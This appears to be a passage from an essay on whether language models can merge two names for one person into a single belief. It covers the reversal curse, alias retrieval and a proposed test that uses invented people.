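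Other work also makes the reversal curse look less like a fixed limit. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with a billion weights and raised its success on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent. It is also sometimes sensible for a model not to reverse a sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that exchanging A and B doesn't always produce a valid inference. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives the example of "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness", which means something different when the two illnesses are swapped.

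### Telling a model that two names belong together

The merging test was designed for this problem, since learning an identity should help a system that has two records more than it helps one that retrieves badly. None of these studies runs the whole test, but some evidence about its last step suggests that the result depends on whether the identity comes from the prompt or from training. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models can use information in a prompt flexibly but are often much more rigid with what they learned in training. If training supplies the identity in one order only, the reversal curse could make a model fail the test even though it has two records and, in a sense, the link between them.

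Stating an identity in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. OpenAI (2026) tested its Privacy Filter, a specialized model that marks personal information in a text, on messages that define an alias. A user writes that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and gives the number under that alias much later. The filter missed more of these numbers when there was more text between the definition and the number. This is a retrieval failure, because the identity was in the text and only the distance changed. Lois's mistake isn't a retrieval failure, because nobody told her who Clark was.

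A proper test needs invented people, because any large model has been trained on many texts that mention Superman and Clark Kent together. Suppose researchers use Slocum and colleagues' method to train a model on thousands of documents about Mara Quill, a singer from Trondheim, and thousands of others about Ilse Tandberg, a beekeeper. The two names belong to the same woman, but nothing in the documents indicates this.

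1. The model answers questions about each woman from her own documents, and doesn't know where Ilse comes from.
2. A prompt states that Mara Quill is Ilse Tandberg's stage name, without mentioning Trondheim.
3. The model now says that Ilse comes from Trondheim.

In a comparison prompt, Mara is Ilse's business partner, and the model should still say that it doesn't know where Ilse comes from. Researchers could repeat the same steps with real pairs of names, such as David Guetta and Jack Back. They would then also have to check whether more time to reason helps even when the model isn't told that both names belong to one person, as it might if the name were only a poor cue for recalling the answer.

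| What the model has | Knows other facts under the second name? | Gives the missing fact after more time to reason? | Gives it after learning the identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected records | Yes | No, unless it works out the identity | Yes |
| One record that the second name retrieves poorly | Sometimes | More often | Yes |
| No record under the second name | No | No | Yes |
| Two records that it can't connect | Yes | No | No |

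The third row is the easiest to mistake for the first. A model that has never encountered the name Jack Back will give the right occupation once a prompt says he is David Guetta, but only because it has learned about Guetta. So the first column matters as much as the last, and tests of aliases have left it out.

A capable model would very likely pass the test with Mara and Ilse, since it could write down that Ilse is Mara, recall that Mara comes from Trondheim, and draw the conclusion. That would be evidence of opacity but not of belief, because the mail-order database passed the same test. Smolin and Wilder's method could help show whether the model also had beliefs. Before and after the prompt, researchers could offer the model bets at various odds on whether Ilse grew up in Norway, and ask it to choose a book for her or a language for a letter to her family. If one degree of belief predicted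 all these choices, and learning that Ilse is Mara shifted them together, a single state would have the opacity of Lois's belief and much of its role.

As in the experiment with Ann and Beth, the model might only be associating the two names. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply to an argument that language models don't think because they aren't rational. They suggest that if models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. The comparison with the business partner would help here, since association alone might lead the model to connect Trondheim with Ilse in that case too. It would also help to ask how many people are in a room that contains only Mara Quill and Ilse Tandberg. A model that has grasped the identity should answer that there is one.

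Even a model that passed all of this would have combined its information in only one conversation, much as Zak could use what he learned about Dr. Helm on Tuesday only until the day ended. Its weights would be unchanged, and it would treat Ilse and Mara as separate people again when the next user asked about Ilse. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degrees of belief can change considerably while it reasons, and they conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to a single run of a model rather than to the model as a whole. On that view, one run has learned who Ilse is, while the others, like Lois, still don't know that the two names refer to the same person. Training the model on the identity in both orders would affect every later conversation, but if Coda-Forno and colleagues are right about reversed facts, it might do so by adding more entries without merging the two records.
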